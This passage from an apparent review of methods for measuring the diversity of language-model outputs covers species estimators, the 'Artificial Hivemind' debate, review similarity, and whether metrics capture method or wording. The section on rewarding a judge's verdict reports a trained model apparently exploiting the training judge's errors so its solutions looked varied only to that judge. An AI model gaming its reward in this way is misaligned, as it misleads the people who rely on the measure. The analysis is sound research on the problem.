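Comparing samples of equal size can still favour the less varied model, because a hundred answers may show nearly everything a repetitive model does but only a fraction of what a varied one does. Wright and colleagues therefore cut their samples down to equal *coverage*, the estimated probability that the next claim belongs to a group already seen. Coverage is roughly $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of groups seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of claims in the sample.

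McCabe and colleagues used coverage to correct entropy instead. They compared estimates from ten answers with a reference value from 100 answers, and their correction reduced the average squared error for all five models on all four question sets. One step in the correction is approximate because it treats the share of probability seen as the share of kinds seen, and these are equal only if all kinds are equally common.

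#### What the estimates assume

These methods assume that answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Making each request in a separate conversation meets this condition reasonably well, but asking for a list of ten ideas does not, because a model that avoids repeating itself within a list will produce too many groups containing only one answer. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied Chao1 to useful fragments of prompts in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They acknowledge that their samplers drew the fragments in batches and that their estimates cover only what those samplers could eventually find.

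Grouping errors distort the bias-corrected Chao1 estimate more than the exponential of entropy or the inverse Simpson index. Suppose a classifier fails to match three of model C's 80 thermostat answers, so that each forms its own group. The exponential of entropy rises from 2.03 to 2.39 and the inverse Simpson index from 1.53 to 1.64, while the Chao1 estimate rises from 4 to 10. An evaluator should therefore read every answer that is alone in its group before calculating Chao1.

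### Why the estimates fail for directed search

A quality-diversity search deliberately uses earlier finds to steer later ones, so its draws are not independent and the chance of finding a given kind keeps changing. Applying Good–Turing to the finished archive would also give a meaningless result. Each cell holds one elite, so every kind appears exactly once, and the estimated probability that the next item is new would be 1.

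Logging every item the search evaluated does not solve the problem. The search may make fifty variations of one prompt that all fall in the same cell, which could make it look as if few kinds remain to be found when the search has only stayed in one area.

Software testers have the same difficulty with *fuzzing*, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Some fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. *STADS* (2018), which applies species estimators to software testing, found that the estimators' bias for one such fuzzer was large around sudden jumps in discoveries and shrank as discoveries slowed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting a correction from ecology that weights each find by 1 divided by its probability of being found. These probabilities are rarely available when the search uses a language model to rewrite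 prompts, but an evaluator can stop midway, predict how many new cells the next thousand items will fill, and compare the prediction with the result.

A separate sample of ordinary answers avoids the problem. If a kind of answer that the search found never appears in a sample of 3,000, its probability is very likely below 0.001.

### Including quality

An evaluator can filter out poor answers before calculating any of these indices. If servicing the boiler counts as a poor answer, model C's other shares become 0.842, 0.105 and 0.053, and its effective number falls from 2.03 to 1.71. In one analysis, Wright and colleagues counted only claims that matched a Wikipedia article. This filter removes many false claims, but also true ones that Wikipedia lacks.

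The effective number after filtering doesn't show what share of answers the filter removed. If 90% of a model's answers are nonsense and the rest are spread evenly over four good ideas, its effective number after filtering is 4, well above model C's. Reports should therefore give the share of answers that passed the filter alongside the effective number.

Weighting keeps every answer but makes good ones count for more. One way is to multiply each term of the expected number of groups by the group's quality $u_i$:

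$$\sum_i u_i \big(1 - (1 - p_i)^N\big)$$

If the four kinds of advice have qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, the sum for ten answers from model C is about 1.76, compared with 2.45 if every kind had a quality of 1. Unlike the QD-score, which adds up the quality of the best item in every filled cell, this sum depends on how likely a user is to see each kind. But like Zhang and colleagues' utility, it mixes quality with variety, so it could rise because the thermostat advice improved or because the model suggested the loft more often.

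## Whether different models give nearly the same answers

When one model gives a stale answer, asking another helps only if the two tend to answer differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that single models repeat themselves and that models from different companies often converge on the same ideas. They warned that people who rely on such models may come to think more alike.

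Earlier studies of repetition often used artificial tasks, such as picking random numbers. Jiang and colleagues instead built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests from logs of real chatbot conversations. Each request has many acceptable answers, as when a user asks for a motto. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, and they describe 25 of the models in detail.

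The researchers embedded the answers and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs in each set of 50 answers from one model to one request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of sets and 0.9 in 44%. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of phone cases shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave an identical motto for a social media page, though both belong to the Qwen family.

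The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In September 2026, Rylan Schaeffer and four colleagues at Stanford challenged the interpretation of these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but they reproduced the basic measurement. They asked 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. They also reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models.

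### Two clusters or one dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the claim about two clusters. In their new answers, the three clustering methods found from 4 to 52 clusters per topic. In the original paper's answers about time, the mixture model found 42 or 44 clusters, HDBSCAN found 5, and the spectral method found 4.

The evidence from the original answers is weaker than it looks from these numbers. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew samples of 750 answers, to match the size of their own set, HDBSCAN found only two or three clusters and the spectral method found one to three. Some settings also gave exactly two clusters on the full set. They call those settings deliberately coarse, but one of them used a smaller minimum cluster size (10) than their main analysis (15) and the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The number of clusters depends too much on such choices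 to settle the argument.

A more direct test is to identify what each answer compares time to. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, did this for both sets of answers. An answer could count under several metaphors, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| | New answers (15 models) | New answers with a single metaphor | Original answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 750 | 617 | 2,150 |
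| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

Another copy of the judge model checked 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched on whether the river was present for all 100 new answers and 98 of the original ones. Two copies of a model could make the same mistakes, but anyone can check whether an answer mentions a river.

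The labels don't support a second large cluster. Weaving was a minor theme in both sets and was not the second most common metaphor in either. However, the 43 models are not the same set as the 25 in the original plot, and all 43 are open models, whose weights anyone can download. Weaving could therefore have been more common in the plotted answers.

The effective number of 6.23 makes the new answers look more varied than most users would find them. It counts every comparison, including those in the 132 answers that offered a menu of several metaphors. These menus came from only five of the 15 models but contained 612 of the 1,229 comparisons, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared nowhere else. Without the menus, the effective number falls to 1.86. In the original answers, one model that wrote long brainstorming lists also supplied over a third of the comparisons, and leaving that model out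 lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

Here an effective number near two reflects one very common metaphor and several rare ones. Two of the 617 single-metaphor answers picked at random would both compare time to a river about 72% of the time ($0.851^2$). The description of two clusters was therefore wrong for these answers, but correcting it makes the models look more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated on one metaphor.

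They argue that the rare metaphors still matter for choosing a remedy. If the models had only two metaphors, they reason, only a change to the models could add a third, whereas a different prompt can bring out metaphors the models already have. This doesn't quite follow, because a metaphor that never appears in 50 ordinary answers may still appear when the prompt changes. So even two clean clusters would not have ruled out prompting as a remedy.

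#### Time compared with other topics

Time was an unusually favourable example for Jiang and colleagues' claim. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues chose before collecting any answers, time had the highest average similarity within models (0.854) and food had the lowest (0.741).

For each topic, the judge model also sorted 100 answers drawn from all 15 models by their main idea, then repeated this with a second sample. On average, the most common idea accounted for 72% of the answers about change and 68% of those about time. For silence, food, hope, beauty and nature, it accounted for only 23% or 24%. Different models therefore give much the same metaphor for some topics but not for others.

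### How similar should two answers be?

An average similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a null, the value to expect if the models were not converging. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison with answers to different prompts and got a median of about 0.11. Only about one such pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

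The two answers in each of those pairs have almost nothing in common. One might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people's answers to the same question in the same language would also easily exceed this null, because they would be on the same topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter null based on pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using the original study's answers, they identified different ideas from clusters of embeddings for 50 prompts and with a judge model that read the text for 15.

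| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to the judge | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

The judge's 20% is the better estimate because clustering can split one idea into several groups, so that pairs of very similar answers count as different ideas. The first clustering method gave unusable results for 34 of the 50 prompts, so the researchers used another that always made five groups, however many ideas the answers contained. But using three or eight groups instead barely changed the median.

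Different ideas are also much more similar to each other for some prompts than for others. Their typical similarity ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts and was above 0.8 for 11 prompts. A single threshold for all prompts will therefore flag some varied sets of answers as repetitive and miss some repetitive ones.

The stricter null weakens the comparison between models the most. Average similarities between models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and different ideas written for the same prompt reach about the low end of that range. For the least similar models, then, the average alone gives no reason to think they share ideas. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models and prompts.

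The evidence of repetition within single models is stronger. In 44% of cases the average similarity was above 0.9, which is about the highest typical similarity between different ideas on any of the 50 prompts. A model probably could not reach such an average without repeating its ideas, its wording or both.

#### Why some of the effect survives

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 when they used *min-p*, a token-sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues divided that 61.2% by their own figures of 32% and 20%, and concluded that pairs of answers to the same prompt exceed the threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They call this a real effect that remains after comparison with their null baseline.

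Some effect was bound to survive, because the null contains only pairs with different ideas, while any ordinary set of answers also contains pairs that share one. Suppose 100 people write metaphors about time, half of them choose the river and the others all choose something different. About a quarter of the pairs then share the river. If all of those pairs exceed 0.8, along with 20% of the rest, the total share is

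$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.40$$

This is twice the null, even though half of these hypothetical people had an idea of their own. A ratio of two or three therefore shows that answers repeat ideas or wording, but not that models repeat them more than people would.

The size of the ratio is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues call the 61.2% a share of pairs, but they say they used the same set-up as for the 79%, which is a share of averages over whole sets of answers. If the 61.2% is also a share of averages, dividing it by a share of individual pairs gives a number with no clear meaning. The 61.2% also describes answers from one model at a time, while most pairs in the null compared answers from different models. Calculating both shares from the same individual pairs, separately within and between models, would resolve both problems.

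There could also be a bias in the other direction, because the null consists of answers written by models. If all models share a style that makes their answers alike, that style raises the null and hides part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found little sign of such a general style. For unrelated prompts, the median similarity was 0.111 between answers from the same model and 0.109 between answers from different models. But models could still share a way of writing about a particular topic, which this test would not detect.

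### Eight models among the fifty closest answers

Jiang and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether different models' answers are hard to tell apart. For each request, they pooled the 50 answers from each of 25 models and selected the 50 most similar of these 1,250 answers. On average, the selected answers came from about eight different models.

If every model's answers were unlike those of all the others, the 50 closest answers would come from one model. Jiang and colleagues gave only this lower reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues added one for the opposite extreme, in which knowing the model reveals nothing about the answer. The selection would then resemble a random draw of 50, and each model would have a 12.5% chance of being absent from it:

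$$25 \times \left(1 - \binom{1200}{50} \Big/ \binom{1250}{50}\right) \approx 25 \times 0.875 \approx 21.9$$

Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, so the statistic seems less alarming once the upper reference point is known. But 25 independent writers answering the same question would not be expected to produce either extreme. Comparing the models with such writers would be more useful, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave that to future work.

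The selection rule also has the problem of favouring near-copies. A model that wrote the same sentence 50 times would fill all 50 places, and the count would be 1 even if the other 24 models had expressed the same idea in their own words. A low count therefore does not prove that models have different ideas. The average of eight does show that some of the closest matches in wording come from different models, as the phone-case example suggests.

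### What changed when the request changed

Jiang and colleagues found that most answers stayed similar under min-p sampling, and concluded that developers should change how they train models to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety. They tested another remedy, rewording the request.

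They wrote five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and used them for all 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a creative metaphor. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling images. The table shows the averages over the 12 topics for that prompt.

| Measure | Original request | Poet wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 | +66% |
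| Effective rank of all answers pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |
| Rao's quadratic entropy of all answers pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 | +30% |

All five rewordings raised these measures on average. Longer answers can't explain the gains from the poet wording, because its answers were about a quarter shorter than the originals.

The rewordings did not clearly make the models differ more. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings and calculated Rao's quadratic entropy for the 15 averages. It rose by 4% under one rewording and fell by 3% to 12% under the other four. Effective rank rose by 7% to 26%, so the averages differed in more ways but generally not by a larger amount. The rewordings mainly made each model more varied, which is less useful to someone who hopes a second model will offer something the first does not.

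Embeddings can also spread out when the vocabulary changes but the ideas don't. As a check, the judge model sorted samples of 100 answers per topic by idea, for the original request and two of the rewordings. Among the answers it could place, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% with the original request to 34% or 35% with the rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to just under 4, but this increase was not statistically significant.

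The result is weak evidence that rewording adds no new ideas, because the method could hardly have detected them. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it. The judge left 20% of the answers to the original request unplaced, so the other 80 could have formed up to eight ideas. It left up to 45% unplaced for the rewordings, and the remaining 55 could form at most five. If a rewording produced 40 answers that each expressed a different new idea, none of those ideas would count. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish many rare new ideas from answers that are hard to classify. They also didn't test whether the reworded requests produced good metaphors.

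### The missing human answers

*Artificial Hivemind* is motivated by the worry that models will replace a wide range of human expression with a narrower one. Testing this requires people's own answers to the same requests. Infinity-Chat includes 31,250 human judgements, but these are ratings of, and preferences among, answers that models wrote.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so may be reproducing a human habit. If 80% of people also chose the river, the models would be no narrower than people on this prompt, but if only 20% did, the models would have lost most of the variety. Identical answers from two models should also be compared with people's answers, since people often complete the phrase "as busy as a" the same way too.

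Schaeffer and colleagues asked online workers to answer three prompts, but did not use the answers as a human baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A usable comparison would need some proof that people wrote the answers.

Fifty answers from one model are repeated attempts by the same source, and one person asked 50 times might also repeat themselves. To assess the worry about society, a study would need to compare one answer from each of 50 people with the answers that 50 users would receive, whether they all use one model or several.

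### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer review offers something close to a human baseline, because several people are asked to review the same paper. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. An AI-text detector had labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both this study and the reassessment by Schaeffer and colleagues.

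Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 between AI-generated reviews and 0.467 between other reviews, a small gap of 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of AI-generated reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

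The comparison group contained every review that the detector had not labelled as fully AI-generated, including those that people wrote with AI assistance. If such assistance makes reviews more alike, the gap between AI and unassisted people would be larger than 0.29. But the AI-generated reviews were longer, and when Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews within the same range of lengths, *d* fell to 0.14.

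Each pair concerned two different papers, so this result mainly shows how much reviewers reuse the same kinds of comment, not whether two reviewers of one paper say the same things. To test that, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers and compared these reviews with the conference's own, using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

| Average similarity between reviews of the same paper | Conference reviews | AI reviews |
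|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |

Conference reviews of the same paper have an average similarity of 0.811, which is above the 0.8 threshold, yet they wouldn't be considered a hivemind. The average drops to 0.658 when the summary and the list of strengths are left out, so much of the similarity comes from describing the same paper. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that a score of 0.8 means little by itself. Scores for short creative answers may behave differently from scores for long reviews, so 0.811 can't serve as the missing baseline for metaphors.

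But the same table is also the best evidence here that different models converge more than people do. The AI reviews were almost as similar when only their criticisms were compared, although the two models came from different companies. The models' scores for the papers also had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 between the conference's reviewers.

Baumann and colleagues call the conference reviews human, but they seem to have included the AI-generated ones. The 60 papers had 238 reviews, about four each, which matches the conference's average when AI-generated reviews are counted. Removing the AI-generated reviews would probably widen the gap.

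The experimental set-up may have exaggerated the gap. Both models received the same detailed instructions and the same required format, while the conference's reviewers worked independently. The AI reviews were also about three times as long, although length correlated only weakly with similarity. Real users would give models more varied instructions, which may partly explain why the effect was so much smaller among the actual conference reviews. Baumann and colleagues also note that embeddings don't show whether two reviews make the same criticism. People would have to match the individual points to find out.

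### What remains in dispute

Both groups found that repeated answers from one model have high cosine similarity, and that the river is the dominant metaphor for time. They disagree about whether these measurements show a "hivemind". Jiang and colleagues think they do, and that it could narrow human thought. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the case unproven, because an unknown part of the similarity comes from answering the same question. The reviews suggest that models' writing can be more alike than people's even after allowing for the shared question, but they cover one kind of writing, and only two models wrote the reviews in the controlled comparison.

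## Whether a descriptor registers substance or wording

Cosine similarity is reliable, meaning that it gives the same number every time for the same two texts and the same embedding model. It may not be valid, meaning that it captures what its user cares about. A descriptor can have one property without the other. For example, a program that sorted advice on cutting heating bills by its number of commas would be reliable, but its groups wouldn't show how many ways there are to cut a bill.

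Mathematics is convenient for testing validity because people can often tell which method a solution uses, however it is worded. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether common diversity measures respond to a solution's method or only to its wording.

### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues compare only correct solutions to the same problem. By their definition, two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

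- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the problem is set up, such as defining a new function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as treating a figure with coordinates or with classical geometry

One of their problems is to find the length of the bisector of angle $C$ in a triangle with sides $AB = 9$, $BC = 12$ and $AC = 15$, where the bisector meets $AB$ at $D$. Six solutions by the same model all first find that $D$ divides $AB$ into lengths of 5 and 4, and all reach the answer $4\sqrt{10}$. Four then use the standard formula for a bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. A mathematician could reasonably count these as three approaches, or as two because the standard formula follows from Stewart's theorem. The word "meaningfully" allows this kind of disagreement.

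To see how much people disagree, the researchers collected 80 pairs of solutions to 20 competition-style problems. Two people from a group of 17 with degrees in engineering-related fields labelled each pair as the same approach or different approaches. They agreed on 80% of the pairs overall, 91% in algebra, but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Half of the pairs shared an approach according to the researchers' earlier labels, so two people guessing at random would agree about 50% of the time, which makes 67% closer to guessing than to full agreement.

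The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves and used the resulting 80 labels as the reference. GPT-5.2, their main judge model, matched the reference on 85% of pairs. They present this as comparable to the 80% agreement between people, but that figure measures how often people matched each other, not the reference. A person's labels match the reference on all 64 undisputed pairs and, on average, half of the disputed ones, or 90% overall. Although this comparison favours the people, whose labels helped create the reference, it suggests that the judge is somewhat less accurate than the 80% figure implies.

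A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% of the labels but made different mistakes. The counts below for disputed pairs follow by subtraction.

| Pairs matching the reference | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed (64 pairs) | 62 | 57 |
| Disputed (16 pairs) | 6 | 11 |
| **All (80 pairs)** | **68** | **68** |

GPT-5.2 was very good at the clear cases. On the 16 disputed pairs, it matched the researchers' decision less often than guessing would, although that is too few pairs to conclude much. This may be partly because the researchers had told it to merge doubtful cases, after early versions of the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation.

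There is also evidence that differences under this definition have practical consequences. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve each problem 16 times and took its most frequent answer. Accuracy was 65.2% when all 16 solutions followed one plan and 71.6% when they were divided among four plans. GPT-5.2 generated those plans. When GPT-4o-mini generated its own, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 69.8%.

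### Shared setup and paraphrase

Common measures can go wrong in both directions, and a simple one shows why. *Bigram distance* compares the pairs of adjacent words in two texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the collections of word pairs, then

$$d = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose every solution contains 100 word pairs. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Two solutions | Word pairs in common | Distance |
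|---|---|---|
| Different approaches, short shared setup | 40 | 0.75 |
| Different approaches, long shared setup | 70 | 0.46 |
| Same approach, similar wording | 80 | 0.33 |
| Same approach, reworded | 30 | 0.82 |

Most solutions to a problem restate its conditions, go through the same first steps and present the answer in the same format. This shared text makes different approaches look alike. Rewording a solution makes one approach look like two.

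Lee and colleagues tested the effect of shared setup by calculating, for each problem, what share of a typical solution's words also appear in the other correct solutions. The median was 61.2%. In the half of the problems with more overlap, bigram distance and cosine distance were both much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs. This is a correlation across only 20 problems, and problems whose solutions share many words may also have approaches that are harder to tell apart for other reasons. Removing the shared text and measuring the distances again would be a more direct test.

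In the paraphrase test, the researchers produced three rewrites of each solution at two levels. The lighter level changed only local wording or notation, for example turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. The heavier level also changed the presentation, such as from compact to wordy. Even after the lighter rewrites, pairs of solutions that used the same approach were further apart than the original pairs that used different approaches. The heavier rewrites added little further distance.

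This shows that rewording alone can outweigh a change of method, but not how often that happens in practice, because the researchers compared reworded same-approach pairs with different-approach pairs in their original wording. If one model writes all the solutions in a similar style, wording may vary less than it did in the test. Rewriting both kinds of pair would show whether any of the difference between them remains.

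### Telling two approaches from three

A measure that makes mistakes on single pairs might still rank whole sets of solutions correctly. To test this, Lee and colleagues selected 469 problems with at least three workable approaches and had the judge sort correct solutions by approach. They then drew two sets of four solutions, one covering one more approach than the other, and recorded how often a measure gave the more varied set the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

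Five measures were tested: bigram distance, self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of equations that are unique, and a method that has a language model break each solution into steps before comparing embeddings of the steps. All five did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. The pattern was the same for three models and on a harder set of problems.

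Part of this drop occurs because average distance levels off as a set becomes more varied. Three of the measures use this average, which is taken over six pairs when there are four solutions.

| Approaches among the four solutions | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 |

Going from one approach to two changes four pairs, but each further approach changes only one. Lee and colleagues argue that the distances are at fault, not the averaging, because the measures also made errors on single pairs. But those errors were about as frequent as the errors in the easy case, comparing one approach with two, which suggests that the averaging matters too. Both problems contribute, since a distance that was always 0 for the same approach and 1 for different approaches would rank every set correctly.

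The judge's mistakes may also lower the scores in the harder comparisons. If the judge splits one approach into two, a set with two approaches is labelled as having three, and a perfect measure would look wrong.

Whatever the cause, these measures can detect a model that solves every problem in one way, but when a model already varies its methods, a higher score is weak evidence that it uses more of them.

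### When training rewards the measure

An imperfect measure becomes less trustworthy when a model is trained to score well on it. The training method DIVER rewards correct solutions, with a bonus for differing from the model's other solutions to the same problem. One version of the bonus rewards different wording, and another rewards equations that the other solutions don't contain. A related method, DQO, rewards embeddings that are spread out.

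Lee and colleagues trained small models with these methods and measured *approach coverage*, the expected number of distinct approaches a judge finds among 16 correct solutions. This is a count, unlike the coverage of an archive, which is a share of cells. The table gives the results for a model with three billion parameters.

| Approach coverage | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
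| Before training | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DIVER, wording bonus | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, equation bonus | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| DQO, embedding bonus | 1.85 | 1.77 |

Both judges found fewer approaches after every kind of training, so the bonuses did not preserve the original range. It is less clear whether they made any difference compared with ordinary training. GPT-5.2 found the fewest approaches with the wording bonus, while Claude found almost as many with that bonus as with ordinary training. Across three training runs from random starting points, the average number of approaches was 1.61 with the wording bonus and 1.71 without it, a gap about as large as the variation between runs.

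DIVER did keep up the quantity it rewarded. To see where the extra variety in wording came from, Lee and colleagues divided the gain between steps 25 and 100 of training into three parts. If $\alpha$ is the share of solution pairs with the same approach, and $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ are the average distances for the two kinds of pair, then

$$\Delta TD = \bar\alpha\,\Delta\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\bar\alpha)\,\Delta\mu_{\text{diff}} + \Delta\alpha\,(\bar\mu_{\text{same}} - \bar\mu_{\text{diff}})$$

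where $TD$ is textual diversity, $\Delta$ is a change and a bar is an average over the two steps. The first part, greater variation within the same approach, accounted for 80.6% of the gain.

That percentage should be compared with what uniform rewording would produce. Suppose 80% of pairs share an approach throughout, and every distance grows by 0.1 because the model rewords everything a little more. The first part is then $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ out of a total of 0.10, or 80%. With about 1.5 approaches in 16 solutions, most pairs probably did share one, so a figure near 80% could just reflect how common those pairs were. The figure still supports the main conclusion, because a gain from a wider mix of approaches would have appeared in the third part. The analysis of the equation bonus avoids this problem by separating sets of solutions with one approach, which gained many more distinct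 equations, from sets that mixed two, which changed little.

People had judged DQO more favourably in the paper that introduced it, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025). Participants compared four responses from a DQO-trained model with four from a baseline and gave a score between 0 and 1 for which set was more diverse. The average over 18 prompts was 0.66 in favour of DQO. This doesn't contradict the maths result, since people judging diversity can give credit for differences in wording, tone or detail as well as in method.

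#### Rewarding the judge's verdict

One remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues had a smaller judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, group the correct solutions by approach during training. Each solution in a group of $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If all eight attempts at a problem were in one group, each received about 0.35, while a solution in a group of its own received 1.

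| Approach coverage | Qwen, used in training | GPT-5.2, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.70 (−16%) | 1.79 (−22%) |
| With the judge's bonus | 1.66 (−18%) | 1.43 (−38%) |

With the bonus, coverage fell by 18% according to the judge that awarded it and by 38% according to the independent judge. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than Qwen before training and fewer afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge would tell apart. Two other formulas for the bonus gave similar results.

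Ordinary training also produced a gap between the judges (16% and 22%), so the bonus doesn't explain the whole difference between 18% and 38%. Compared with ordinary training, adding the bonus lowered GPT-5.2's count from 1.79 to 1.43 and left Qwen's almost unchanged, so it didn't raise even the count it rewarded. The model may have exploited Qwen's errors just enough to hide a real loss of approaches.

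It is also possible that GPT-5.2 became less accurate. The 80 labelled pairs came from models that had not gone through this training, so they don't test whether GPT-5.2 agrees with people about solutions written under pressure from another judge. Having people label some of the new solutions would settle this. The experiment also used only one size of model, as Lee and colleagues point out.

### Why embeddings do better on everyday sentences

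*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests whether diversity measures detect different ideas or only different wording. Online workers wrote several different responses to a prompt, then chose one and rephrased it five times. The wording varies in both sets, but only the first contains different ideas. On a subset of examples where variety of wording did not indicate which kind of set it was, measures based on shared word sequences had almost no correlation with the variety of ideas. Measures based on neural networks also did much worse on that subset than on the full collection.

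Such tests can contain unintended cues. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) proposes a measure based on how improbable each new text is according to a language model. It notes that many of the rephrased responses in this subset are unusually dramatic endings. A language model gives these endings a low probability, so this kind of measure may score them as varied when they are only unexpected.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 measures on sets of short sentences. Each sentence, usually written by a language model, had to make sense and include given words, such as "dog", "walk", "park", "take" and "couple". GPT-4o rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked how often each measure agreed with these ratings about which of two sets was more varied. They used ratings because GPT-4o, when asked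 to choose between two sets directly, picked the second in 87% of cases, even though the order was random.

| Agreement with GPT-4o (sentences by GPT-4-turbo) | Sensible sentences | Nonsensical or scrambled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (self-BLEU) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% |

The researchers recommend measures based on embeddings, but most of the advantage comes from nonsensical and scrambled text. On another task, explaining why an absurd statement is absurd, the two measures agreed with GPT-4o equally often (77%). People checked GPT-4o's verdicts only on sensible sentences, not on the nonsense, where the measures differed most. Five people compared 70 pairs of sets, and GPT-4o agreed with each of them 80.6% of the time on average, though the people agreed only moderately with one another.

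Some of the results don't depend on GPT-4o. Scrambling the words of every sentence adds no ideas, but it raised the diversity score based on shared wording from 79.5 to 96.8. The Vendi score rose only from 2.67 to 2.72. Paraphrases exposed a fault in one embedding measure, the average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour. Sets with two sentences and one paraphrase of each scored 3.1, while sets with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and a different sentence scored 9.5, even though both kinds of set contain two ideas. The second kind scored higher because the different sentence has no close neighbour, which raises the average.

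Embeddings probably do better here than in maths because a different idea for a sentence usually changes what the sentence is about. For example, a couple might walk the dog in one sentence and leave it at home in another. Two solutions to a geometry problem are about the same triangle even when their methods differ, so most of what an embedding represents stays the same. Good results on one task therefore don't show that a measure works on another.

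The right descriptor depends on the purpose of the measurement as well as the task. With their tool *emb-diversity*, Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models when measured with embeddings of meaning, but 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models with embeddings trained to represent style. Someone who wants to know whether models write in one voice needs the style result, even though Lee and colleagues wanted to exclude differences in style.

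### Agreement about methods and about single outputs

Measures often rank models or sampling methods alike, which is surprising given how much they disagree about what is varied. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, compared a judge model, embeddings and shared wording on 58,090 responses. The responses covered 60 combinations of three models, four sets of prompts and five ways of getting varied answers. *Diversity* was the variety within ten responses to a prompt, and *novelty* was how far a single response departed from ten ordinary responses. The table shows rank correlations.

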